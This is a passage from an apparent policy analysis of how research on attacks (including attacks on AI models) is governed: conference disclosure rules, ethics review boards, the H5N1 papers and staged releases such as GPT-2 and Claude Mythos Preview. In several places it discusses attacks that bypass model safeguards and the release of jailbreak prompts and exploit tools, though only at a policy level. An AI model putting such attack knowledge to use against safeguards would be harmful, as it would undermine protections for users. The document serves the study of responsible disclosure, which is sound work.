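| To all responsible parties | 16 | 4 |
| To some | 1 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 19 |

The difference in full disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 by Fisher's exact test), although with so few papers the true gap could be from about 20 to 75 percentage points. The totals also slightly understate the security papers' record, because two of the six teams that reported no disclosure explained why. One said that the latest version of the software had already fixed the flaws, and the other said that the owners of the affected blockchain programs were anonymous.

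Many of the papers appeared at the same conferences. Six of the privacy papers came from PETS, a specialist privacy conference with no papers in the security sample, and none of those six reported full disclosure. Without PETS, 16 of 23 security papers reported full disclosure, compared with four of 13 privacy papers. That gap is still large, but the evidence for it is much weaker (p = 0.04). At USENIX, one of five privacy papers reported disclosure.

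Researchers at the same conferences behaved very differently, but they also faced different rules, so the gap doesn't show that custom matters more than rules. Several conferences asked authors to disclose vulnerabilities in their calls for papers, but Koch and colleagues found no call that explicitly required disclosure of privacy problems. NDSS, for instance, asked for a disclosure plan when a paper reported a "potentially high-impact vulnerability", which doesn't cover an unlawful cookie banner. If every author had simply followed the call, we would expect much the same gap.

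A fairer test compares security papers at venues with and without a disclosure clause. For each year, Koch and colleagues randomly drew one security paper from each group of venues with similar policies. Eight of the 23 papers came from venues whose calls did not ask for disclosure, and at least three of those eight reported full disclosure. For one of the three, published at ACM CCS in 2022, the researchers reported flaws in many small apps to Tencent, which runs the platform. So some researchers disclose without a written request from the conference, but eight papers are too few to show whether they do so as often as researchers who receive a request.

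The same comparison for 2024 covers far more papers, and those at conferences with disclosure rules mentioned disclosure more often. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX set out expectations for disclosure that year, while ACM CCS gave authors minimal guidance. At the first three conferences, 25% of papers mentioned disclosure (205 of 825), compared with 16% at ACM CCS (52 of 329). A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

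However, much of the difference comes from USENIX. Without it, the figures are 21% and 16%, a gap that chance could more easily explain (p = 0.06). ACM CCS has also long published a lot of cryptography, where authors less often find a flaw in somebody's product. The figures are consistent with a modest effect of disclosure clauses, but a difference in subject matter could also produce them.

Interviews offer more support for custom as the explanation. Sri Ramulu and colleagues talked to 24 researchers, most of whom had no formal training in ethics and had learned from supervisors, colleagues and earlier papers. Vulnerability researchers linked ethics with informing the people affected, and some kept a section on ethics or disclosure in the template they use for every paper. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also cite some evidence that written codes have little influence on their own: McNamara and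 colleagues (2018) found that the ACM's code of ethics did not significantly affect software professionals' decisions. But a code that nobody enforces is a poor guide to the effect of a rule that can get a paper rejected. People also often don't know where their habits came from. A student may inherit a disclosure section from a supervisor without knowing that it was added to the template years earlier because a conference asked for it.

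Researchers also have selfish reasons to disclose. Koch and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers treat the identifiers assigned to newly discovered vulnerabilities as a sign of impact. An author who reports a flaw and receives an identifier therefore has a stronger paper, whatever the field's rules or customs.

A privacy researcher may have no equivalent reward and a harder decision about whom to tell. Telling a regulator might get the developer fined, while telling the developer privately might help it avoid a fine it deserves. One team in the sample told developers instead of the authorities to spare the developers financial harm. Another notified 23 companies and drew on evidence that websites are more likely to comply if the message comes from a legal academic and mentions fines. Because there is so little agreement about whom to tell, Koch and colleagues argue that privacy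 research has no disclosure standard. They doubt that conferences should simply extend the security rule to it.

Custom therefore seems to explain the disclosure of ordinary software flaws better than the compulsory ethics section does, since researchers commonly disclosed such flaws before any leading conference required one. It is harder to tell whether custom also explains it better than the disclosure clauses do, because the two have coexisted at most leading conferences for years and probably support each other. A reviewer who always warns vendors will expect other authors to do so, and a clause gives that reviewer grounds to insist.

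Rules may affect disclosure differently in research on attacks against AI models. None of the 80 language-technology papers that Lent and colleagues audited declared coordinated disclosure, so there was little sign of a custom in that field. A clear rule might achieve more there than in software security because there is more room for improvement, or less because few reviewers would think to enforce it.

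### Testing the USENIX rule

Researchers could measure the effect of the rule that USENIX introduced for 2025 with a method called difference in differences, which compares the change at USENIX with the change at comparable conferences without the rule. Suppose that, among papers that found a flaw in someone else's system, the share reporting a warning rose from 40% to 60% at USENIX after the rule and from 40% to 50% at the other conferences over the same period. The method would attribute ten of the 20 points at USENIX to the rule and the other ten to changes across the field.

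This reasoning holds only if disclosure at USENIX would have followed the same trend as at the other conferences without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the trends were similar in earlier years. If disclosure at USENIX was already rising faster in 2022 and 2023, the method will overestimate the rule's effect.

The rule also must not affect which papers the study includes. Coders should use a paper's technical content to decide whether it had something to disclose, with the venue, year and ethics section hidden. Otherwise, the paper's own discussion of disclosure could make a borderline flaw look more serious and lead coders to include the paper.

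ACM CCS and NDSS are the best comparison conferences because neither made the ethics section compulsory for every paper in 2025 or 2026. The rule can still affect them, because a team that USENIX rejects may send the same paper to ACM CCS a few months later, with the ethics section already written and any warning to the vendor already sent. Hantke and colleagues caution that conferences influence one another in this way and that the effects may appear in papers only after a delay. This spillover would raise disclosure at the comparison conferences and make the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

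No study seems to have made this comparison yet. The two closest studies are both from 2026. Hantke and colleagues' keyword count ends just before the rule took effect. Koch and colleagues' sample includes only three papers from USENIX 2025, and two of them are about privacy.

### How many papers the test needs

Suppose that 40% of teams with a flaw to disclose report doing so without the rule, and that the rule raises this to 55%. We want an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a simple comparison of two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

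n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 173 papers per group

Here 0.475 is the average of the two rates and 0.15 is their difference. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

The full design compares four groups of papers, those from USENIX and those from the comparison conferences, each before and after the rule. Each group adds its own sampling error, so the error variance is about twice that of a comparison of two groups. The study therefore needs about twice as many papers in each group, or roughly 345, for a total of nearly 1,400. Detecting a rise of 7.5 points instead of 15 would take about four times as many papers.

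There may be just enough papers on vulnerabilities in general. In 2024, 118 USENIX papers mentioned disclosure. If those were 70% of the papers with a flaw to disclose, as in Koch and colleagues' security sample, USENIX published about 170 such papers. If they were 40%, it published about 295. One year's papers would fall short of the target for a cell, but two years' would come close to it or exceed it. The compulsory text lasted for two symposia, in 2025 and 2026.

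AI attack papers are only part of that total, so a study limited to them would probably miss all but a very large effect. Researchers could include smaller conferences, but these have different rules and attract different authors. It would be more practical to measure the effect across all vulnerability papers and then check whether AI papers show a similar pattern, without expecting a precise estimate for AI papers alone.

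More papers would not fix every weakness, because USENIX was the only one of the conferences to introduce the rule in 2025. If something else happened there that year, such as a change of chairs or a run of papers on a popular kind of flaw, its effect could look like the rule's.

### Changes that could look like an effect

In 2025, USENIX also cut its submission rounds from three to two and began requiring authors to share their artefacts or justify withholding them, according to its call for papers. If a paper was accepted, they had to make the artefacts available before the final version was due. A team that knows it must soon release attack code has a good reason to warn the vendor first, so the sharing policy alone could have increased disclosure.

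The request for disclosure also became less specific. Koch and colleagues found that the USENIX calls for 2023 and 2024 specifically mentioned security vulnerabilities, while the 2025 call referred only generally to "ethical disclosure practices". A before-and-after study would therefore measure the combined effect of a stricter demand for ethics text, a vaguer disclosure clause and a new policy on artefacts.

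Rejections could also make conduct appear to improve. Suppose 100 teams submit papers with a flaw to disclose, and 40 of them have warned the vendor. USENIX rejects 20 of the papers without review because they lack an ethics section, and only two of those 20 teams had sent a warning. Of the remaining 80 teams, 38 sent one, so the rate rises from 40% to 47.5% even though no team sent an extra warning. The number of rejections in this example is realistic, since USENIX turned away over 20% of submissions in the first round of 2025, but nobody has published how often those authors disclosed. A study could avoid the problem by following every submission, including the rejected ones, but only the conference has those records.

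The rule may also have changed what authors report more than what they do. If 50 teams in 100 warn the vendor but only 40 mention it, a rule that persuades the other ten to mention it will raise the reported rate from 40% to 50% without any extra warnings. Koch and colleagues think unreported disclosure is unlikely in their sample because some privacy authors did report theirs, but that is weak evidence about the authors who wrote nothing.

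An author can also make the opposite error and exaggerate a warning that was late or went to the wrong address. Public records could help correct both errors. Vendors often credit the researchers who report a flaw, and the dates in their security notices can show when a fix appeared. People studying disclosure could also ask authors for the date of their first message to the vendor and check a sample of the emails.

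Dates are especially important because USENIX allowed preprints during review. A team could post an attack in September, write to the vendor in November, and truthfully report disclosure in its final paper. A disclosure should therefore count only if the team warned the vendor privately before the first public version appeared, and the length of the embargo should be recorded separately. Otherwise a rule that led authors to send late, largely useless warnings would look like a success.

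Competition between researchers can shorten or eliminate the embargo. When several teams are close to the same result, each has a reason to post first and secure the credit rather than wait for a vendor. This pressure is probably stronger in popular subjects. If a popular kind of attack drew more rival teams to USENIX than to the other conferences in 2025, those teams might have given vendors less notice that year even if the rule was making everyone else more careful.

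A change in subject matter could also be mistaken for an effect of the rule. If USENIX accepted more papers on software flaws and fewer on language models after the rule, disclosure would rise simply because software researchers disclose more. The study should compare papers on the same subject, ideally about systems whose owners were equally able to fix them.

### Natural experiments still to use

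USENIX accidentally created a small comparison group for its 2025 conference. Papers that it had provisionally accepted for 2024, subject to major revision, could return for 2025, and USENIX encouraged but did not require their authors to follow the new ethics guidelines. These papers can be compared with new submissions, which had to follow the guidelines. But reviewers had already asked for changes to the returning papers, possibly including a warning to the vendor, so they are not typical, and any difference between the two groups would at best suggest that the rules had an effect.

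The first submissions under the rule are also a poor test of its full effect. Authors had only a few weeks between the August 2024 announcement and the 4 September deadline, so most of the research must already have been complete. They could still contact a vendor but could hardly redesign a study. The 2026 papers are a better test because their authors had time to plan for the requirement.

Two smaller conferences changed what they ask about disclosure itself, so they offer a more direct test. According to Koch and colleagues, ACSAC did not mention ethics in its call for papers until 2023, when it asked authors to discuss steps such as how they planned to disclose vulnerabilities before publication. IEEE Euro S&P told authors to follow responsible disclosure practices from 2022 to 2025. In 2026 it cut that instruction and kept only a general one to consider and address harm. If the instruction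 affected disclosure, then disclosure at Euro S&P should have risen relative to similar conferences after 2022 and fallen again in 2026. Few other explanations would predict both changes. These conferences publish fewer papers than the leading four, so only a large effect would be visible.

USENIX will soon provide a similar test, because it stopped requiring ethics text for the papers it began accepting in August 2026. If disclosure falls at the 2027 symposium without a matching fall at ACM CCS or NDSS, that would be the best sign so far that the requirement had changed what authors did. If disclosure stays level, the result will be harder to interpret, since authors may have kept a habit they formed under the rule or may never have needed the rule to disclose.

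## Does earlier review by a committee work better?

Conferences review an attack after it has been developed, so an ethics statement can change the wording of the paper and the release of code, but not the decision to develop the attack. A review at the planning stage could influence that decision too.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) measured how much late review changes papers. ICLR publishes rejected submissions and their reviews, so the researchers could follow papers after the conference no longer had influence over the authors. They found later public versions of 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. In 217 cases, the authors had done nothing visible about the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 (17%) had new methods or procedures that addressed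 the concern, such as removing identifying details from data or restricting access to the data.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences make authors submit their plans for an early ethics review before they can submit a full paper. But late review can explain only part of the result. The researchers counted decisions about release and access as procedures, which authors can change as easily after a rejection as before it, yet procedures changed in only 71 of the 446 cases. Part of the reason may be that some flags had nothing to do with release, but the review histories suggest another. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had been rejected. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip". An author with that attitude would probably ignore early advice as well, unless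 the reviewers controlled something he or she wanted.

The 17% figure is also a rough measure of influence, because some authors might have made the same changes without a flag, and any who abandoned a project because of a flag are missing from the sample.

### Review as a condition of funding

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Researchers had to complete the review before they could receive a grant from the university's main AI institute.

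Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their proposal, describing the risks to society, the principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that put the principles into practice. The institute selects the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit and sends only those to the ESR panel, whose members come from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two members read each proposal, score their concern from one to five and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then clears some and asks the other teams to respond. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that this exchange takes one to two weeks. When the panel is satisfied, it recommends that the institute release the money. It can also recommend against funding, though the institute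 makes the final decision.

The organisers added the question about design decisions after seeing early statements, in which researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The same tendency appears in attack papers.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 16 back for discussion: all six large ones and ten of the 35 smaller ones. It eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects and received answers from 23 of the projects. Of those who responded, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. With so few answers, the true share could be from 37% to 77%.

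That 58% is not directly comparable with the 17% of flagged ICLR papers that changed, because the first figure comes from researchers describing their own work and the second from outsiders comparing two versions of a paper. The ESR interviews allow a somewhat fairer comparison. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed (25%) could name something they had changed, though six more expected the process to shape later decisions. One of the four was considering reorganising a whole project around privacy, which would be almost impossible after submission, so early review can lead to deeper changes.

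Even these answers are self-reports, and nobody measured the researchers' habits beforehand. A few had applied to this programme because it included an ethics review. Researchers may also be reluctant to tell a university that its new process was a waste of time, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme.

The panel was better at spotting misuse than at preventing it. Researchers mentioned dual use in ten of the 35 smaller proposals, and panellists raised it in eight. Panellists identified at least one new risk of some kind in 26 proposals but suggested specific ways to reduce harm in only six. One team, which was developing models to analyse remote-sensing data for sustainability research, acknowledged that authoritarian states could use them for surveillance but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. The panellists objected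 that naming malicious use does nothing to stop it, but they cleared the project without asking for a reply. Happe and Cito found the same gap between recognising misuse and acting on it in published papers, so earlier review does not automatically close it.

A later account is more encouraging about individual cases but has no new figures on changes to research. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the US National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals and that deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. One team planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realised that someone could use the software to find poisons. The panel thought the team's proposed safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and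 returned to the ESR for help. In response, the ESR developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The people who run the ESR wrote this account, and there seems to be no independent evaluation.

The ESR panel's scores help decide which teams must respond. An evaluator could therefore compare projects just above and just below the cut-off and check whether those above it took more precautions in their published papers. This would measure researchers' conduct rather than what they say about themselves, but few of the 160 proposals would lie close to the cut-off, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

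Funding review can operate on a much larger scale than at Stanford. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed the ethics of every proposal it considered for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. But Prunkl and colleagues observe that funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits to the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harms.

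A bigger problem with funding review is that much attack research doesn't need a grant. A student can test a commercial chatbot with a subscription and a few free weeks, and a company's security team uses the company's budget. Funding review is better suited to large projects, such as building an autonomous hacking agent, that need money for staff and computing before they can begin.

### Why university ethics boards rarely help

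University review boards also see research before it starts, and they don't depend on grants. But they only cover research on human subjects, so they seldom examine attack research. Under US federal rules, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein and colleagues explain that boards such as Stanford's don't regard a study as human-subjects research if its subject is an algorithm and not a person. An attack on a copy of a model in a laboratory therefore doesn't need their approval, even if others could use it to do great harm.

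A board can also review a study without reviewing its most dangerous part. If researchers wanted to test whether employees fall for fraudulent emails written by a language model, the board would ask how they plan to protect the employees who take part. Under the federal rules, the board should not consider long-range effects, such as what criminals might do with the published system.

Changing the rules would not be enough, because many boards lack the expertise to judge such risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) draws on eight expert interviews and on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It describes committees whose members are often unpaid volunteers and have too little time and training to assess AI research. The committees' principles come from medicine, where researchers deal directly with patients, and fit poorly when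 the people at risk never meet the researcher.

Some companies have created their own broader committees. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists two, established at Microsoft Research in 2013 and at Google DeepMind in 2019. Companies can tailor these committees to their research. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found that companies often keep the committees' procedures and decisions secret, so outsiders can't tell how they review attack research.

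Researchers without access to a suitable committee could consult individuals instead. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests that authors invite a person outside the project to question their plans, and that conferences or professional bodies recruit experts whom authors can ask for advice. This would take little money or time, but it would mainly reach people who already care about the problem, as Bernstein and colleagues argue about voluntary schemes in general.

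Any early review can also miss harms, because committees traditionally assess a project once, before it begins, and many harms become apparent only later. Late discoveries are especially likely in attack research, where a team measuring a model's reliability may accidentally find a way to bypass its safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends several reviews for high-risk projects, including one at publication. Under that approach, an early committee review would supplement the conference's review rather than replace it.

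### Listing who could be affected

A team can do part of this work itself through stakeholder analysis. USENIX required this analysis in 2026, but it is most useful before a project starts. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* defines a stakeholder as any person, group or institution that can affect the research or be affected by it. Direct stakeholders include the people who maintain the system under study, while indirect ones, such as its users, may never hear of the research. The guide recommends listing stakeholders when the team sets its goals and revising the list when it works out its methods in detail. The team can then change the design, seek outside oversight or change its publication plans.

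One of the guide's examples is its authors' own project, a tool that finds security flaws in the network software of small internet-connected devices. The example lists the software's developers, the manufacturers that build it into products, the people who use those products, and attackers. Including attackers draws attention to two risks. Attackers could exploit the flaws described in the paper before the developers fix them, or use the tool to find new flaws in other software. A private warning to the developers addresses the first risk but not the second, which depends on who gets the tool. A team that notices both risks at the start can allow time for repairs and decide early whether to release the tool.

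The example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it changes research, because the tool's creators had published their paper in 2023, two years before they wrote the guide. A team analysing its own project also has nobody to challenge convenient omissions, as a committee could.

### The bird flu papers

Biology has more experience with outside review of dangerous research before publication. The best-known case concerns H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported making versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

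The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review the papers. On 20 December 2011, officials passed on its advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request was not binding. Board members later said, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that they had agreed unanimously and knew of no precedent for the recommendation in the life sciences.

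In January, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but it lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. Both teams revised their papers to clarify the results, and the board met again at the end of March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board now voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to six for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that its benefits would take longer to arrive.

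The government accepted the majority's advice in April, according to a statement by Francis Collins (2012), then director of the US National Institutes of Health. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May, about four and a half months after the request to remove details, and Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after it. NSABB (2012) dates both submissions to October 2011, but *Controversial bird flu study published* (2012), a Canadian Press report in Canadian Poultry Magazine, dates Kawaoka's to August. His paper therefore took between seven and nine months to appear.

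Reviewers delayed the papers and got the authors to clarify them, but did not keep the methods out of print. One reason was that nobody had a way to share the details only with people who needed them. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, US policy recognised two options for basic research, open publication or classification. Officials could hardly classify work that scientists had done in unclassified laboratories. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that, with one team in the Netherlands and an international journal involved, no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full version.

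The board also concluded that review had come too late. It wanted institutions to identify such risks early in a project, not "when a manuscript is ready for publication". A US policy released that March provided for this in federally funded research on the most dangerous pathogens.

### How often journals intervened

The bird flu dispute was exceptional. In 2003, 32 journal editors agreed to consider changing or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected figures on what journals and a major research funder did afterward.

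| Organisation and period | Papers or proposals screened | Singled out for possible misuse | Stopped for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after the 2003 agreement | 16,000 | 3 | Not stated |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology submissions, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Not stated | 3 | Not stated |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not stated | 2 | 0 |

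About one in 2,600 submissions to the Nature journals was flagged. Many other journals did not screen for dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by Resnik and colleagues in which 7.7% of 155 responding life-science journals had a written policy on such papers and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years.

These figures could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors fail to recognise them. Rappert finds the low numbers remarkable because the United States had increased spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars, much of it for work likely to raise concern.

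Two 2013 papers on a new type of botulinum toxin omitted its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. But according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the authors themselves had asked to withhold the sequence, so the case provides little evidence on whether journals can make reluctant authors do the same. The article also argues that withholding the sequence may have increased the risk.

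*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that editors and advisers eventually chose publication in the other prominent disputes, including those over reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and synthesising horsepox. Editors often asked authors for more detail about their safety measures, much as NeurIPS ethics reviewers asked for extra discussion. Casadevall, reporting to the NSABB on a review of journal policies, found that no journal had a policy for papers that raised security concerns but failed on scientific merit. Authors could presumably send such papers to another journal without mentioning the concern. Nishi and colleagues want AI conferences to prevent the same problem by requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit.

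### Viruses and AI models

Experience in biology suggests that a committee that sees only finished papers may not help much. The NSABB had expert members, access to classified briefings and a government department to pass on its requests, yet it changed its mind about two manuscripts within months. A conference committee has less time and many more papers. It would also have the same difficulty deciding who may see a method it has asked authors to remove.

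AI researchers could copy one tool from biology, a list of experiments that should prompt a security review before they begin. A 2003 report by the US National Academies listed seven kinds, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. A scientist can check a plan against such a list without predicting the plan's effects on society. For attack research, a university or funder might list tools that break into systems without human direction, or methods expected to defeat the safeguards of many models at once. The list would miss accidental discoveries, but it would direct a small committee to the projects that most need its attention.

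The comparison is weaker on control. The bird flu papers were still unpublished when the government intervened, whereas an AI attack may already be on a preprint server. Biology is losing some of this advantage as preprints become more common, although *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. The US government also funded the bird flu teams, which gave it influence over them, and its rules on dangerous pathogens subjected their laboratories to inspection. Someone who attacks a language model may need no public money, special laboratory or licence.

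Repeating a virus experiment takes equipment, materials and practical skill, even with the full method, whereas repeating an attack on an AI model may take only a computer and the authors' code. Publishing an attack can therefore make misuse much easier. But because so little equipment is needed, other people may soon discover the attack independently, so a committee that removes the details may delay misuse only briefly.

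The value of a delay also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A vaccine against a new flu virus takes months to develop and distribute, while a company that runs its own model can sometimes block an attack within days. A delay as long as the one in the bird flu case could therefore protect far more people if the flaw is in a hosted AI system, provided that someone tells the company what to fix. It would help much less with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

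## Does staged or restricted release work better?

Authors and developers can delay a release without waiting for a committee to request it. In a staged release, they publish in steps and watch for misuse in between. If people start to do harm with what is already public, the developer can postpone or cancel the next step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard timetable, because research into the effects on society can take weeks to years.

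Staged release works only if the developer learns something from the early steps and keeps control of the later ones. The first version has to be weak enough that its misuse does little damage, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But if it is too weak for anyone to bother misusing, the developer learns little about the stronger versions. The developer can also lose control of the later steps. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

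### What an attack paper can hold back

A developer can stage a model's release by size or by who may use it. Researchers who publish an attack can release the method, the code and the working prompts separately. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of a publication help different people. An original idea is most useful to skilled attackers who couldn't have thought of it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled attackers, since an expert could write it after reading the paper. By the same reasoning, working prompts are most useful to people with no skill, who only have to copy them.

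Publishing a method and withholding the rest therefore protects against amateurs, who are probably numerous, but hardly at all against experts. Language models weaken even this protection because they can help a reader turn a description into working code. Withholding code also hurts defenders because, as Lent and colleagues point out, they are busy and less likely than criminals to rebuild an attack.

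In 2019, a University of Washington team partly staged the release of Grover, a model they had built to write fake news so they could study the threat. They published the training code immediately, but at first sent the larger version's weights only to researchers who asked by email, then made them public several months later. Releasing code before weights makes sense when training is expensive, because a propagandist with only the code would still have to pay for the computing.

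### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known staged release is that of OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions over nine months. It released a version with 124 million parameters (a rough measure of size) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

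According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The company gave four outside institutions early access to the larger models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect the model's output.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories written by GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for genuine *New York Times* articles. In a second study without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters changed credibility less than going from 355 million to 774 million. This was useful for deciding on the last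 release because it suggested that the full model would be little more dangerous than the version already public.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model fairly quickly began to produce text that matched each ideology. The extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI released its own detector, which identified the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy, and acknowledged that people could use it to learn to avoid detection.

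OpenAI also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion, mostly among people with little technical knowledge, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. OpenAI attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. If so, announcing that the model was too dangerous to release had drawn the attention of people who might misuse it. OpenAI could not monitor well-organised criminals or governments this way, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

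In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. A student at the Technical University of Munich had also replicated it and intended to publish, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI withheld its full model for nine months, until November, but a similar model was public after about six. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could no longer protect GPT-2 once OpenAI had described it and released a smaller version.

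The delay led to several useful studies and a detector, but it's much harder to tell whether it prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse, but the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Salesforce published a comparable language model in full the same year, and OpenAI reported no significant move towards misusing language models after that either. This is weak evidence against the need for a delay, since only a few months had passed and OpenAI couldn't observe the most capable groups. The case shows that a company can stage a release and learn from it, but it can't establish whether doing so prevents harm.

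### When publication helps attackers more

Both sides in the dispute over GPT-2 borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and one of the Brown students objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe thought neither side should assume the comparison held. They proposed asking instead how much a publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

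How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe argue against counting the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, because if every team relied on it, none would hold back. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. The benefit to attackers also depends on whether they read research, whether a paper contains everything they need, and whether they can use knowledge meant for defence to improve an attack. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

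Defenders also gain little from what they already know or can't use. Publication helps them more if it leads other people to work on a solution, but a good solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at a reasonable cost. Flaws differ most on these last two conditions. The table applies the main questions to two cases. The first is a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let a criminal set up a convincing copy of a bank's website, and wolfSSL's developers have since patched it. The second case, from Shevlane and Dafoe, is criminals using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Several of the answers are judgements that a specialist might dispute.

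| Question | The wolfSSL flaw | Imitating a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers discover it anyway? | Quite possibly, as more of them get AI that finds flaws | Well-funded groups might; most fraudsters would not |
| Could they use the publication? | Easily with attack code, less easily without | Easily with a finished tool, hardly at all with only a paper |
| Would defenders learn something they need? | Yes, since developers can't fix a flaw they don't know about | Only a little, because the danger is obvious once the technology exists |
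| Is there a good fix? | Yes, a change to the code | No, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Mostly, though some devices rarely get updates | Only if people and companies change how they check identity |

When researchers find a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, they can tell the developers and publish once most users have installed the patch. Voice imitation has no equivalent patch, so a staged release has no clear end date. A delay gives banks time to change their procedures, but the attack will still work afterwards, so researchers have to choose between withholding a tool indefinitely and releasing it while people are still vulnerable. GPT-2 posed the same problem, because no patch could stop readers from believing the fake news it generated.

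Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis leaves out accidents and every benefit of open science other than security, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing. They were also thinking mainly of AI that deceives people, and people's habits are hard to change. Software is comparatively easy to repair, so by their reasoning, if restricted release works for any AI, it ought to work for AI that finds software flaws.

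### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic tried restricted release in April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

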